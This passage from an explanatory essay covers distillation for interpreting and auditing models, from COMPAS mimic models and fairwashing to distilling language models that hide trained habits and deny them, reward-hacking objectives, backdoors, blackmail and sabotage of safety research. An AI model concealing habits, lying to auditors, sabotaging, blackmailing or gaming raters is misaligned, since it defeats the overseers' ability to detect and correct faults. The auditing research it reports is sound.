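The two models also disagreed about people over 70. Their agreement on earlier offences is some reason to trust the comparison, because a bad copy would probably have got that curve wrong too.

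Tan and colleagues warn that each difference has several possible explanations. Only 3% of the people were aged 18 to 20, 0.5% were over 70 and 19% were women, so either model may be inaccurate for these groups. The designers of COMPAS may have deliberately kept it simple at extreme ages. COMPAS may also be unable to represent combinations of features. In the outcome model, the risk for very young people depended strongly on their gender and the charge, and a score that can't use such combinations might give all of them a lower risk to compensate. COMPAS may also use information missing from the data. The outcomes aren't a neutral standard, because they may reflect historical discrimination against African Americans.

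The researchers designed a test for missing information. Suppose COMPAS uses answers about drug use that are missing from the data, and those answers also help predict reoffending. The mimic model will mispredict the scores of people with drug problems, and the outcome model will mispredict their outcomes. The two models' errors will tend to be large for the same people, so the test checks whether the errors are correlated. For COMPAS the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13. For the New York and Chicago scores, and for a set of loan ratings, it was zero or nearly zero.

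On COMPAS, random forests copied the score no better than far less flexible students, so a shared weakness is probably not why two models would make errors on the same people. Every type of student was typically off by about two points on a scale from 1 to 10. Adding 3,000 people reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98, and cutting the data to 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. Missing features therefore explain the errors better than a lack of data does, and they make the findings on race and gender harder to interpret.

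The loan ratings came from Lending Club, an online lender. In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the predicted risk of default more for loans made in 2007 and 2008, around the US housing crisis, than for later ones. This pattern was much weaker in the mimic model, possibly because Lending Club was slow to update its ratings. An auditor who tested only for racial or gender bias would have missed this difference between the models.

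### When a network can become a compact tree

The New York weights were easy to recover because the teacher was a simple formula. A neural network might also compute a simple rule, but in a form nobody can read. Boix-Adserà asks when an algorithm can extract that rule quickly.

His definition of successful distillation allows the student a small rate of disagreement with the teacher. He calls it PAC-distillation, after PAC-learning ("probably approximately correct"), the standard theory of learning from examples. A PAC-learning algorithm receives a sample of labeled inputs, while a PAC-distillation algorithm receives the inputs and the whole teacher, including its weights. Distillation is never harder than learning, because the algorithm could ignore the weights and use the teacher only to label the inputs. The theory's goal is to find cases in which the weights make distillation much easier.

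Decision trees are one such case. Suppose a network gives the same answers as some tree of depth $r$ on inputs with $d$ yes-or-no features. Finding that tree by querying the network is NP-hard in general, so probably no algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Boix-Adserà avoids this difficulty by making an assumption about the network's activations, known as the linear representation hypothesis.

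Let $\varphi(x)$ be the list of the network's activations on input $x$. Each path $P$ down from the top of the tree corresponds to a set of conditions, such as "high income and no debts". Let $\text{AND}_P(x)$ be 1 if $x$ meets all of them and 0 otherwise. The assumption is that for every such path there is a list of weights $w_P$, no larger than some bound $\tau$, with

$$w_P \cdot \varphi(x) = \text{AND}_P(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

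In other words, some weighted sum of the activations equals 1 for applicants with a high income and no debts, and 0 for everyone else. The algorithm uses this to find the tree:

1. For each single condition, such as "high income", check whether a weighted sum of the activations can reproduce it. Discard the conditions that fail.
2. Add one more condition to each of those that passed, and check again. Continue to depth $r$.
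3. From the combinations that passed, assemble the tree that agrees with the network most often.

The search stays manageable because activations of limited size can represent only a limited number of these combinations with small weights. Boix-Adserà proves that the running time is polynomial in the number of features, the size of the tree and $\tau$, among other quantities, but exponential in the tree's depth. If all inputs are equally likely, the exponential term disappears.

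He tested the algorithm on networks that had learned random trees over 100 features. With the most thorough search, it recovered all 15 trees of depths two to four. At depth five, it recovered four out of five, and the remaining one matched on 97% of inputs. It had to check about 540,000 of 2.5 billion combinations.

The theorem applies only if the network computes a small tree. These networks did because their training data was generated by a tree. A network that recognises photographs or writes text almost certainly doesn't, and Boix-Adserà suggests looking for other classes of simple models better suited to what such networks compute.

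### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects explanations of this kind for decisions that can seriously affect people's lives. She argues that an explanation which matched the original model everywhere would make the original unnecessary, so anyone who still needs the original has an explanation that is wrong somewhere. If a student agrees with its teacher on 90% of cases, it is wrong about how the teacher decided the other 10%, and a defendant cannot know whether their case is one of them.

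Even perfect agreement wouldn't show how the model decides, because the student may use different features. Suppose the furniture shop ignores addresses and gives each customer a credit score equal to their income in thousands. Customers in the north of the city earn 40 on average and those in the south earn 30. If the auditor's data includes addresses but not incomes, the best possible student predicts 40 for the north and 30 for the south. The auditor could wrongly conclude that the shop marks people down for living in the south.

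Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake. Its journalists fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that race mattered even after they allowed for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and it may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

The objection also applies to Tan and colleagues' finding on race. According to Rudin, COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, and Tan and colleagues' test suggests the data lacks some important ones. Race in their mimic model may partly stand in for the missing factors, as the address does for income.

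But they had a broader aim than finding out whether COMPAS takes race as an input, and they include race in the mimic model even when they know that the score doesn't use it. A lender that removes race from its data can still end up with a biased score, because income and education are correlated with race. The mimic model can show that two groups get different scores despite having the same recorded history, which is worth knowing even though the model can't show the mechanism behind the difference. Rudin makes a similar distinction when she proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

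Rudin's argument from imperfect agreement is weaker. If a student fails to match its teacher on 10% of cases, an auditor with the teacher's outputs can check which cases those are. If they are all loans under £500, the student may still be a good guide to mortgages. Boix-Adserà's experiments are also a partial counterexample, since the extracted trees matched their networks almost perfectly and people still needed an algorithm to find them. Rudin would already count a network with a perfect readable copy as interpretable, but someone may have to distil the network to discover that it is.

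Rudin would rather use a transparent model from the start. She argues that complex models are often no more accurate when the data consists of meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. A list of three rules based on age and earlier offences predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data. Tan and colleagues' results on reoffending support her. Their additive outcome model ranked a reoffender above a non-reoffender 74% of the time, compared with 73% for a random forest.

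*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes her proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. This rule would rarely permit a score like COMPAS. It helps less with language models, for which nobody has a transparent replacement of similar ability. It also doesn't help an outside auditor, who has to examine whatever model the company has chosen.

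### Fairwashing

In Distill-and-Compare, the auditor trains the student. If the company trains it instead, it can choose which student to show. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines its title term as promoting the false impression that a model respects some ethical value, and shows how a company could do this by explaining an unfair model with a fairer one.

They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups in how often the model gives a certain answer, such as "high income". Suppose a bank has equal numbers of male and female applicants and approves 30% of the men and 17% of the women, a gap of 0.13. A student that copies every decision, except that it approves 13 more of every 100 women, has a gap of zero and still agrees with the bank on 93.5% of applicants. A student with high fidelity can therefore still hide the bank's discrimination.

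A real student must also be simple enough to read. The researchers' algorithm, LaundryML, searches for short lists of rules that minimise

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

where $K$ is the number of rules, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how much unfairness and length count. It produces 50 candidates, from which a dishonest company could pick the most convincing. The teachers were random forests. One predicted income from US census data, and the other predicted reoffending from ProPublica's data.

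| Task | Teacher's unfairness | Student's unfairness | Student's agreement with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

A separate auditing tool ranked the features by their influence on each model. Gender ranked second for the income teacher and last for its student.

Explaining one decision at a time makes deception even easier, because the student only has to match the teacher for one person and be fair among similar people. The researchers took 2,634 women whom the income model had put in the lower bracket and, for each one, found a list of rules that gave the same answer and had no gender gap.

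Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that a student made to deceive one group of complainants usually works on other people too. They tested four datasets, several kinds of teacher and four measures of fairness. Students less than half as unfair as their teacher still agreed with it on more than 92% of cases for income, 96% for bank marketing, 90% for credit-card default and 81% for reoffending. Agreement was similar on people the students had not trained on. It also stayed high when the teacher was replaced. One student agreed with its original teacher, a neural network, on 95% of cases, and with three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%. A company could therefore update its model and keep using the old explanation.

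The 2021 study also proposes a way to estimate the risk. The auditor finds the least unfair student that reaches a given fidelity, instead of accepting one student. If that student is about as unfair as the teacher, the company can do little to hide the teacher's unfairness. If it is much fairer, a fair-looking student is no evidence of a fair teacher. For logistic regression students, the range of possible unfairness was wider on the income data than on the reoffending data.

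Fairwashing depends on the auditor seeing little besides the student. An auditor who has the teacher's decisions, and knows which groups to compare and who belongs to each, can calculate the gap without a student. They can also measure the student's fidelity for each group separately. In the bank example, the student agrees with the bank on all of the men but only 87% of the women, and every disagreement is over a woman the bank rejected.

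### Language models in readable form

*From Prompts to Trees* (2026) applies these ideas to language models. It uses a language model to generate rules for classifying rows of a table, then a statistical procedure to arrange the rules into a decision tree. The tree takes far less computation to run than the language model but inherits its biases, and the rules may be wrong if the model has little information about the subject. Like Frosst and Hinton's trees, the tree replaces the original model rather than providing a way to audit it.

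In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer to an audit. They looked for a short rule that gives the same answers as a small language model fine-tuned to sort texts into two classes, such as toxic and harmless. The rule uses up to 16 yes-or-no variables, each named after a word. To set them, the researchers translated the model's intermediate activations into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The variable "hate", for example, is on when "hate" scores near the top. The rule adds up the weights of the variables that are on.

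Rules with a single variable matched 76.7% of the classifiers' decisions on average, and rules with 16 variables matched 88.8%. Similar rules that checked whether 16 words actually appeared in the text matched 71.7%. Agreement varied a lot by task, from 98.3% for spam messages to 75.0% for sarcasm, where always giving the more common answer would have matched 54.8%.

The names of the variables are easy to misread, because on average the named word appeared in the text only about 10% of the time that its variable was on. In one toxic comment, the variable "hate" was on at the words "dark" and "shameless". When Gao and colleagues deleted those two words, the classifier's answer changed to harmless. Across the six tasks, deleting the words that a rule pointed to moved the classifier's output in the predicted direction 12 percentage points more often than deleting random words did. These deletion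 results are better evidence than agreement alone that the rules pick up something the classifier uses, though one deletion can change several variables at once.

The rules were much less faithful where the classifiers made mistakes. On 281 texts that a classifier got wrong, the rule gave the same wrong answer 66.2% of the time. Rules with the same variables, but with weights fitted to the correct labels, did so 63.7% of the time. Fitting the weights to the classifier's answers therefore did little to help the rules reproduce its particular errors, which are often what an auditor most wants to find.

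Gao and colleagues also built a version that runs without the classifier. A small network reads the text and predicts which of the 16 variables would be on, and the fixed rule turns those predictions into an answer. When the network was trained only to predict the variables, this answer matched the classifier's 91.1% of the time. When the researchers also trained it on the classifier's probabilities, agreement rose to 93.3%, but its predictions of the variables got worse (the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.686 to 0.655). This fits Rudin's objection, since the student matched the classifier's answers more often while identifying the evidence behind them less accurately.

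An auditor could also ask a language model how it decides. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 720 fine-tuned models, each of which had learned a secret decision tree for questions such as whether to buy a certain car. Some also learned to explain their tree correctly, some learned to give a false explanation based on irrelevant features, and the rest learned no explanation. Another language model then tried to work out each tree from ten example decisions.

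When the explanations were true, reading them worked at least as well as any tool for inspecting the model's internals. When they were false or missing, the best tools measured how strongly each feature affected the output, and they improved predictions of the model's decisions by three to five percentage points. Several popular methods of reading activations gave no reliable benefit. Ten examples is far fewer than the thousand or more that TREPAN uses for each question, so an auditor who used more examples might do better. But these rules had at most four levels and used ten clearly labelled features, so they were far simpler than anything an auditor would look for in a commercial chatbot.

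## Can a distilled model help one AI system audit another?

Nobody can yet distil a whole chatbot into rules that a person can read. But an auditor, which may itself be an AI system, can use an opaque student. It can run the student beside the teacher and look for inputs on which they disagree. It can study the student in place of the teacher, if the student is easier to obtain or worse at hiding things. Or it can question the student about the teacher's text while the student learns from it.

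### Disagreement as a warning

The comparison needs a measure $d$ of how much two outputs differ and a threshold $t$. The auditor flags an input $x$ if

$$d\big(T(x), S(x)\big) > t$$

Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot has a hidden fault and approves any refund if the customer's message contains the word "marzipan". If the distillation data never included that word, and the student started without the fault, the student would treat such a message like any other. The two models would give different answers, and the rule would flag the message. (Distill-and-Compare also looks for disagreement, but between a copy of a score and a model of real outcomes.)

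Stephen Casper argued in his 2023 post *Seven strategies for tackling the hard part* that if a model does something harmful only on unfamiliar inputs, its internal computation on those inputs must differ from what developers observed on familiar ones. Compressing the model to keep only what familiar inputs require might therefore disrupt the harmful computation, even if nobody has identified it.

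In the comments, a reader proposed the flagging rule as a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection, then asked whether it had any advantage over using the student alone. The student alone needs less compute, since only one model runs, and it always gives an answer. Flagging lets the developer use the teacher's answers, which may be better, but only when they are close to the student's. The reader concluded that the student alone seemed preferable.

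A reply accepted this for the rule as stated, but pointed out that mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to flag an output only when the model produced it for an unusual reason, which would cause fewer false alarms. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains the idea with a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the security cameras will show. It may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will stay where it is, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. A faithful student would predict the same picture in both cases, so comparing its outputs with the model's would miss the theft.

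The reader's argument is strongest when the threshold is strict, because the teacher's answers then add little to the student's. A looser threshold lets through more of the teacher's better answers and probably more of its harmful ones. But an auditor, unlike a developer choosing which model to release, wants to learn about the teacher, and can run both models on old conversations and read only the ones where they disagree.

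Most of those disagreements will be innocent. Suppose the teacher gives harmful answers to 100 of a million inputs, the rule flags 90 of them, and the two models also differ innocently on 1% of the rest:

| Teacher's answer | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged inputs, or about 0.9%, produce harmful answers. The rule still saves work, because an auditor would read an average of about 112 flagged inputs to find one harmful answer, compared with 10,000 inputs chosen at random. If an AI reviewer then checked the flagged inputs, recognising 90% of the harmful answers and clearing 99% of the harmless ones, it would pass on 81 harmful answers and about 100 harmless ones, few enough for people to read.

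An innocent disagreement rate of 1% is optimistic. The ImageNet student described earlier disagreed with its single-network teacher on 14.5% of photographs. That rate would produce about 145,000 false alarms, and only one flag in 1,600 would be real. Language models are even harder to compare, because two good replies to the same question rarely use the same words.

The rule may also catch fewer than 90% of the harmful answers, because it can't flag a harmful answer that the student also gives. Such answers may be common, given how readily misalignment passed to students in the experiments by Askin and colleagues.

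### Small public copies of large models

Outside researchers usually can't examine the weights of the largest commercial models. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a law requiring any company that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" model within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, a similar architecture and the same training data, and the company would finish its training by distilling the large model into it. Researchers could look for faults in the analog and develop remedies for them, and the company could apply what they learned to the large model.

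The main evidence is that some fixes made for one model also work in others. Upadhyay and colleagues cite experiments by Oozeer and colleagues on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. A steering vector stopped the model from responding to the trigger. Oozeer's group then trained a small network to translate the vector for two larger models with the same kind of backdoor, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. The trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5%. Andrew Lee, Melanie Weber and colleagues moved seven steering vectors from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, where they worked about as well as vectors made for the larger model.

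These results show that a known remedy can work on a somewhat larger model, but not that a fault found in a small model exists in the large one, or that a small model without a fault has a safe teacher. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, so the models differed less in size than an analog and its teacher would. Translating a vector also requires access to the large model's activations, so outsiders would depend on the company to test their remedies. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour may appear only in frontier models, and that research on this kind of transfer is at an early stage.

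They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. This is probably too low if the analog has to use the same training data. They allow 5,700 GPU-hours for the initial training, which is enough for about 170 billion tokens if each GPU completes about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. Even the small Gemma model in the unlearning experiments was originally trained on 2 trillion tokens. Training the analog on that many would cost about $800,000 at the same prices. This is still around 1% of the frontier budget, so cost is not the strongest objection.

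Security may be a bigger problem. If findings carry over from the analog to the large model, an attack developed on the analog might too. Upadhyay and colleagues would require a security evaluation before release, but the evaluators would have to anticipate attacks that thousands of people could then spend years looking for.

Results from Google's models give some support for using stand-ins of the same size. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* describes versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had supervised fine-tuning but none of the later training. They scored much like the production versions on safety tests. However, they started from the same pretrained weights as the production versions, which a small analog can't do.

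### Copying a fault without its disguise

An auditor can compare the teacher with a distilled student, which works best if the student lacks the teacher's fault, or study the student in the teacher's place, which works only if the student has the fault. The auditor doesn't know in advance whether it does. Even if the student is very faithful, the fault may be as hard to find in it as in the teacher. An unfaithful student may have lost the fault or picked up others, so its behaviour is weak evidence about the teacher.

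In an invented example, one teacher in ten has a hidden fault. After distillation, 60% of the faulty teachers' students show a fault, and 2% of the clean teachers' students also appear faulty. The probability that a teacher is faulty then rises from 10% to 77% if its student shows a fault, but falls only to about 4% if the student shows none. To make the test more informative, the auditor needs a student that copies the fault but not the teacher's ability or tendency to hide it.

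Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, tested whether this is possible. Their teachers came from AuditBench, a collection of language models with secret habits, and all were versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. One subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another tried to make users emotionally attached to it. Each of the 14 teachers had also learned to deny its habit when asked. The experiment had three steps:

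1. Have the teacher answer ordinary chat prompts.
2. Train the original Llama model to match the teacher's probabilities for its 20 most likely tokens at each point in those answers.
3. At many stages of training, ask the student 50 questions such as "What makes you different from other AI assistants?" and count how often it admits the habit.

The students admitted the habits much more often than their teachers did. The table gives averages over the 14 habits, using the stage of training at which each student's admission rate was highest.

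| Instructions during questioning | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 4% | 16% |
| Honesty prompt | 7% | 40% |
| Direct-question prompt | 22% | 65% |

Using the best result from many stages favours the students, but a control student distilled from a harmless teacher had the same advantage. Under the direct-question prompt, the control student appeared to confess to each of 12 of the 14 habits at most 1.5% of the time. The rate reached 16.5% for the other two, self-promotion and seeking emotional attachment. When pressed to name a hidden goal, the student often gave a made-up one about keeping users engaged. It already did this before distillation, so auditors need to question an undistilled copy too.

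The extra confessions also helped an AI auditor that didn't know what to look for. Prasanna and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 three randomly chosen answers from a model and asked it to describe any hidden habit. With the direct-question prompt, Claude identified at least the right topic 78% of the time from the students' answers and 38% from the teachers'.

The students didn't learn about the habits just from examples in the training text. One teacher became more and more peppy as a conversation went on, which the training data couldn't show because every conversation in it had a single reply. Its student still described the habit in over 80% of answers, compared with 22.5% for the teacher. In a separate test, removing every example that openly displayed a habit did not significantly change how often students described their habits.

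The student's starting weights mattered a lot. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, which has the same pretrained weights as the teachers but different later training, confessed in 63% of answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on the same text as the main students, confessed in only 18%, less often than the teachers themselves. This counts against analog models, because the 8-billion-parameter student is already larger, relative to its teacher, than the proposed law would allow. An analog would share more of its teacher's training data, which might help, but it couldn't share the teacher's starting weights.

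The method also nearly failed with a second group of teachers, which had been trained to deny their habits using a different technique, KTO. These teachers admitted their habits in 0.3% of answers, and their students did so in 7%. Prasanna and colleagues think the teachers could no longer report their own habits, so the students had little information about them to learn. A tool that translates activations into words named the habit 32% to 41% of the time in the first group of teachers, but only 5% or 6% in the second. The researchers consider this explanation more likely than the alternative, that the students learned the denial as quickly as the habit.

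The researchers now suggest distilling a suspect model into its own earlier version, from before reinforcement learning. Usually only the developer has that version, and a frontier model's earlier version might already be capable enough to deceive an auditor. The AuditBench teacher models denied their habits because they had been trained to, and none had to recognise a test or plan a deception. The experiments also didn't include reasoning models.

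### A student too small to copy everything

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) based their method on imperfect copying. They gave 3-billion-parameter Llama models a hidden preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta. The preference showed up in answers to questions about animals or drinks, but almost never elsewhere. An auditor who didn't think to ask about soft drinks would probably miss the preference for Fanta.

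In this experiment, the auditor had both the suspect model and the original model it came from. Talaei and colleagues kept the original model's weights fixed and attached a cartridge, a small set of trainable numbers that affects the model as if it had read a few extra tokens before each prompt. They trained the cartridge on 5,000 ordinary prompts to make the original model match the suspect one. Two AI auditing agents then questioned the original model with the cartridge attached. The table shows how often each agent found the preference in 30 sessions.

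| Model questioned | Owls, Petri | Owls, AuditBench agent | Fanta, Petri | Fanta, AuditBench agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 37% | 13% | 33% | 17% |
| Student with a cartridge | 70% | 30% | 100% | 67% |
| Student trained with LoRA | 10% | 6% | 47% | 20% |
| Student with all weights trained | 17% | 11% | 47% | 40% |

The larger students did learn to prefer Fanta, naming it 70% and 74% of the time when asked about drinks. But they also learned not to reveal this preference elsewhere, so the auditing agents rarely found it.

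To explain this, Talaei and colleagues compare the suspect model $T$ with the original model $B$. For each possible next token $y$, the change in its log-probability is

$$\Delta(y,x) = \log T(y \mid x) - \log B(y \mid x) = \Delta_{\text{bias}} + \Delta_{\text{rest}}$$

The first part, the bias, pushes towards the same few tokens on every prompt, while the second makes small changes that vary from prompt to prompt. On a question about gardening, the bias might raise the log-probability of "Fanta" by 2 while the second part lowers it by 1.9. The suspect model is then only about 1.1 times as likely as the original to mention Fanta. A student that only has the capacity to learn the bias is about 7.4 times as likely as the original to mention it.

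Their measurements fit this account. For the owl model, the eight strongest patterns in the change contained 86% of the bias but only 51% of the total change. Cartridges equivalent to 16 tokens worked best, because smaller ones couldn't hold the bias and larger ones began to copy the concealment.

The method still worked after further training on school arithmetic. Petri detected the owl preference in 93% of sessions with the cartridge and about 27% with the larger students. The method was weaker on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the cartridge raised detection from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta.

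A cartridge may be unusually well suited to these faults because Talaei and colleagues created the preferences by training models to behave as if they had read a biased instruction, and a cartridge works much like an instruction. They accept that the method may do worse on backdoors, poisoned data or more complicated biases, such as political framing. They had also told Petri to look for this general kind of preference. An auditor would also need to know how often the method exaggerates a harmless preference in a clean model.

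Prasanna and colleagues got good results from LoRA students, while Talaei and colleagues did not. Training in denial may explain the difference. The AuditBench models learned their habits first and then learned to deny them, and students may learn the two at different speeds, whereas the Fanta model had no separate training in denial. In both studies, the successful students started from a model with the teacher's own pretrained weights, so a "weaker" student had less training or fewer adjustable numbers, not a smaller network.

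An auditor wants a model's faults to transfer to the distilled model, so it should probably also use many different prompts. In a separate experiment, Prasanna and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed but used 1,000 examples 16 times each instead of 16,000 examples once. The transfer of a hidden preference for an animal fell from 34% to 2%. Repeating fewer examples would help a developer who wants to leave a fault behind.

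### Questioning a student while it learns

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposes using the student to report on its teacher. The misaligned teacher mentioned earlier quietly sabotages some of the safety research it writes. At the start of distillation, the student is honest but too weak to recognise the sabotage. By the end, it may understand the sabotage well enough to reproduce it, but may also have become willing to lie. Partway through, it may understand what is wrong with the examples and still be honest enough to say so.

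The auditor would therefore stop at intervals and ask the student about the examples it had just trained on. Greenblatt suggests three ways to improve the odds:

- Put the most suspicious examples last, so that the student is as capable as possible before it meets them.
- Train the student to be honest, especially about examples it couldn't understand until it had trained on them.
- Ask the questions in a very different format from the teacher's text, so that the student is less likely to answer as the teacher would.

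The idea assumes that the bad examples are the only source of serious misalignment. If the student picks up the teacher's aims from harmless text first, it may start lying before it understands the sabotage. An honest student might also say what it thinks a person would believe instead of what it has worked out. Greenblatt doubts the student's word would persuade sceptics. But the auditor could show them the examples it had identified, and people might be able to see the sabotage for themselves.

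Prasanna and colleagues tested part of this idea by questioning students throughout training. For several habits, confessions rose sharply and then declined. The researchers suggest that the student learned the habit quickly and the denial more slowly. The decline largely disappeared when the teacher had never learned to deny its habit, which supports that explanation. So a student can reveal more partway through training than it will later. But the questions were about the student's own behaviour. Testing Greenblatt's proposal fully would require planting sabotaged examples and checking whether the student could identify them.

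Access to training data can determine whether an audit succeeds. In an exercise described by Anthropic, four teams investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that secretly tried to get high scores from the systems that rate AI replies, even by exploiting their errors. The three teams with access to the training data found this hidden objective, and the team without that access failed. The three teams were helped by a small set of documents in the data that explained the objective almost completely. An auditor who distils a model has all the data used to train the student, but that data may contain nothing as revealing.

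### Removing data to find a cause

Greenblatt also suggests repeating the distillation without some of the data. If $b$ is the rate of some behaviour, such as blackmail, the effect of a group of examples $A$ within the data $D$ is

$$b(S_D) - b(S_{D \setminus A})$$

where $S_D$ is the student trained on everything and $S_{D \setminus A}$ is the student trained without $A$. Repeating the original training would usually cost too much, but distillation can be cheap enough to run many times. Greenblatt proposes using it to study why reward hacking affects a model's behaviour on other tasks.

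Researchers have tried several times to identify the cause of a behavior by removing data, mostly without success. Google DeepMind found that deleting role-play prompts hardly changed a student's tendency to blackmail, and Prasanna and colleagues found that deleting every open display of a habit had little effect. *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research from November 2025, reports that removing examples of reward hacking from the distillation data didn't remove the misalignment that went with it.

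A behaviour with many sufficient causes would produce these results. Suppose the data has 20 groups of prompts, and any ten of them are enough to teach the student to blackmail. Removing any one group would not stop the blackmail, so an auditor who removes them one at a time might wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

Google DeepMind therefore prefers to replace the teacher's answers with another model's. It also ran the test in reverse, using Gemini's answers only for the role-play prompts and Olmo's data for everything else. The student still learned to blackmail, so those answers were enough to cause the behaviour. The same test showed that Gemini's answers to prompts that mentioned dates were enough to confuse the student about the year. When the researchers mixed the two sources at random, date confusion rose roughly in proportion to Gemini's share, while blackmail seemed to emerge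 with less of Gemini's text.

Replacing answers is, on its own, weaker evidence about causes, because new answers can correct a behaviour that came from somewhere else. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) gives an example with the Llama student that denied facts about China. Honest answers to a set of questions nearly eliminated the denial, but those questions weren't in the original data, so they can't have been its source. When the original teacher answered the same questions instead, the student's rate of denial rose from about 35% to 48%.

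Outside researchers can afford these experiments. In one of Conmy's tests, generating the teacher's text cost about $3 and training the student about $30. But results vary between runs. Three students trained on the same blackmail data, differing only in random choices, blackmailed in 21% to 31% of trials, so an auditor would need several runs to detect an effect of a few percentage points. Even a clear result explains only how the student acquired the behaviour, and the teacher may have acquired it another way, for example during reinforcement learning.

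### A theorem about an untrusted student

In the examples so far, the auditor suspects the teacher. The post *Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI* considers the opposite case. The teacher is trustworthy but slow, perhaps a panel of human experts, and a powerful AI that may be hostile builds the student. The student could agree with the teacher on almost every input and still make one catastrophic error. The post proves that, in a simplified setting, a person can use the same untrusted AI to guard against this.

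The teacher $T$ and student $S$ are functions that take $n$ yes-or-no inputs. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- For some constant $c$, a circuit of at most $n^c$ elementary logical operations can compute $T$. Call the class of all such functions $\mathcal{G}$.
- Chance selects one dangerous input $x^*$, with every input equally likely. The person doesn't know which it is.
- The person can query $T$ and inspect $S$ during testing, but can't consult $T$ after release.
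- The person has a limited amount of time, which grows only polynomially with $n$. The AI has unlimited computing power and may lie.

The person can then, with high probability, flag $x^*$ whenever $S(x^*) \neq T(x^*)$. If the AI is honest and has built a correct copy, the person flags only a small fraction of all inputs. The proof gives a procedure:

1. Ask the teacher about $m$ random inputs. Let $H$ be the set of all functions in $\mathcal{G}$ that match its answers.
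2. Have the AI state how many functions are in $H$ and prove it through an interactive proof, a series of random questions that would almost certainly expose a false claim.
3. After release, have the AI prove for each new input $x$ that a large share of the functions in $H$ give the answer $S(x)$.
4. Flag the input if the AI can't prove this or if it ever cheats.

The person never has to list the functions in $H$. With enough samples, all of them are close to the teacher. A function that disagrees with $T$ on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs has at most a $(1-\epsilon)^m$ chance of matching all $m$ answers. The probability that any such function remains in $H$ is therefore at most

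$$|\mathcal{G}|\,(1-\epsilon)^m \le |\mathcal{G}|\,e^{-\epsilon m}$$

The logarithm of $|\mathcal{G}|$ grows polynomially with $n$, so a polynomial number of samples makes this probability tiny. Nearly all the functions in $H$ then agree with the teacher at a random input such as $x^*$. If the student gives a different answer at $x^*$, few functions in $H$ agree with the student, and the AI can't prove otherwise.

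The post lists several weaknesses. The person needs the AI's help on every input after release, though a single message from the AI can be enough. The theorem covers only one dangerous input, though the author thinks it may be easy to extend to more. It also requires that input to be chosen at random. If the AI could choose the input, it might find one of the rare ones on which most of $H$ disagrees with the teacher. It could then build a student that gives the majority's wrong answer, and truthfully prove that most of $H$ agrees with the student.

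The assumption that a small circuit can compute the teacher is also hard to check when the teacher is human judgement. One argument is that human values as a whole may be very complicated, but a rule for merely acceptable behaviour, such as not killing everyone, could be fairly simple.

The main obstacle to using the procedure is the amount of computation the AI must do. The AI's proofs depend on counting the functions in $H$, and even circuits with a few hundred operations can compute more functions than there are atoms in the observable universe. The author says that removing the need for such extremely hard computations is one of the steps required to make the theorem useful.
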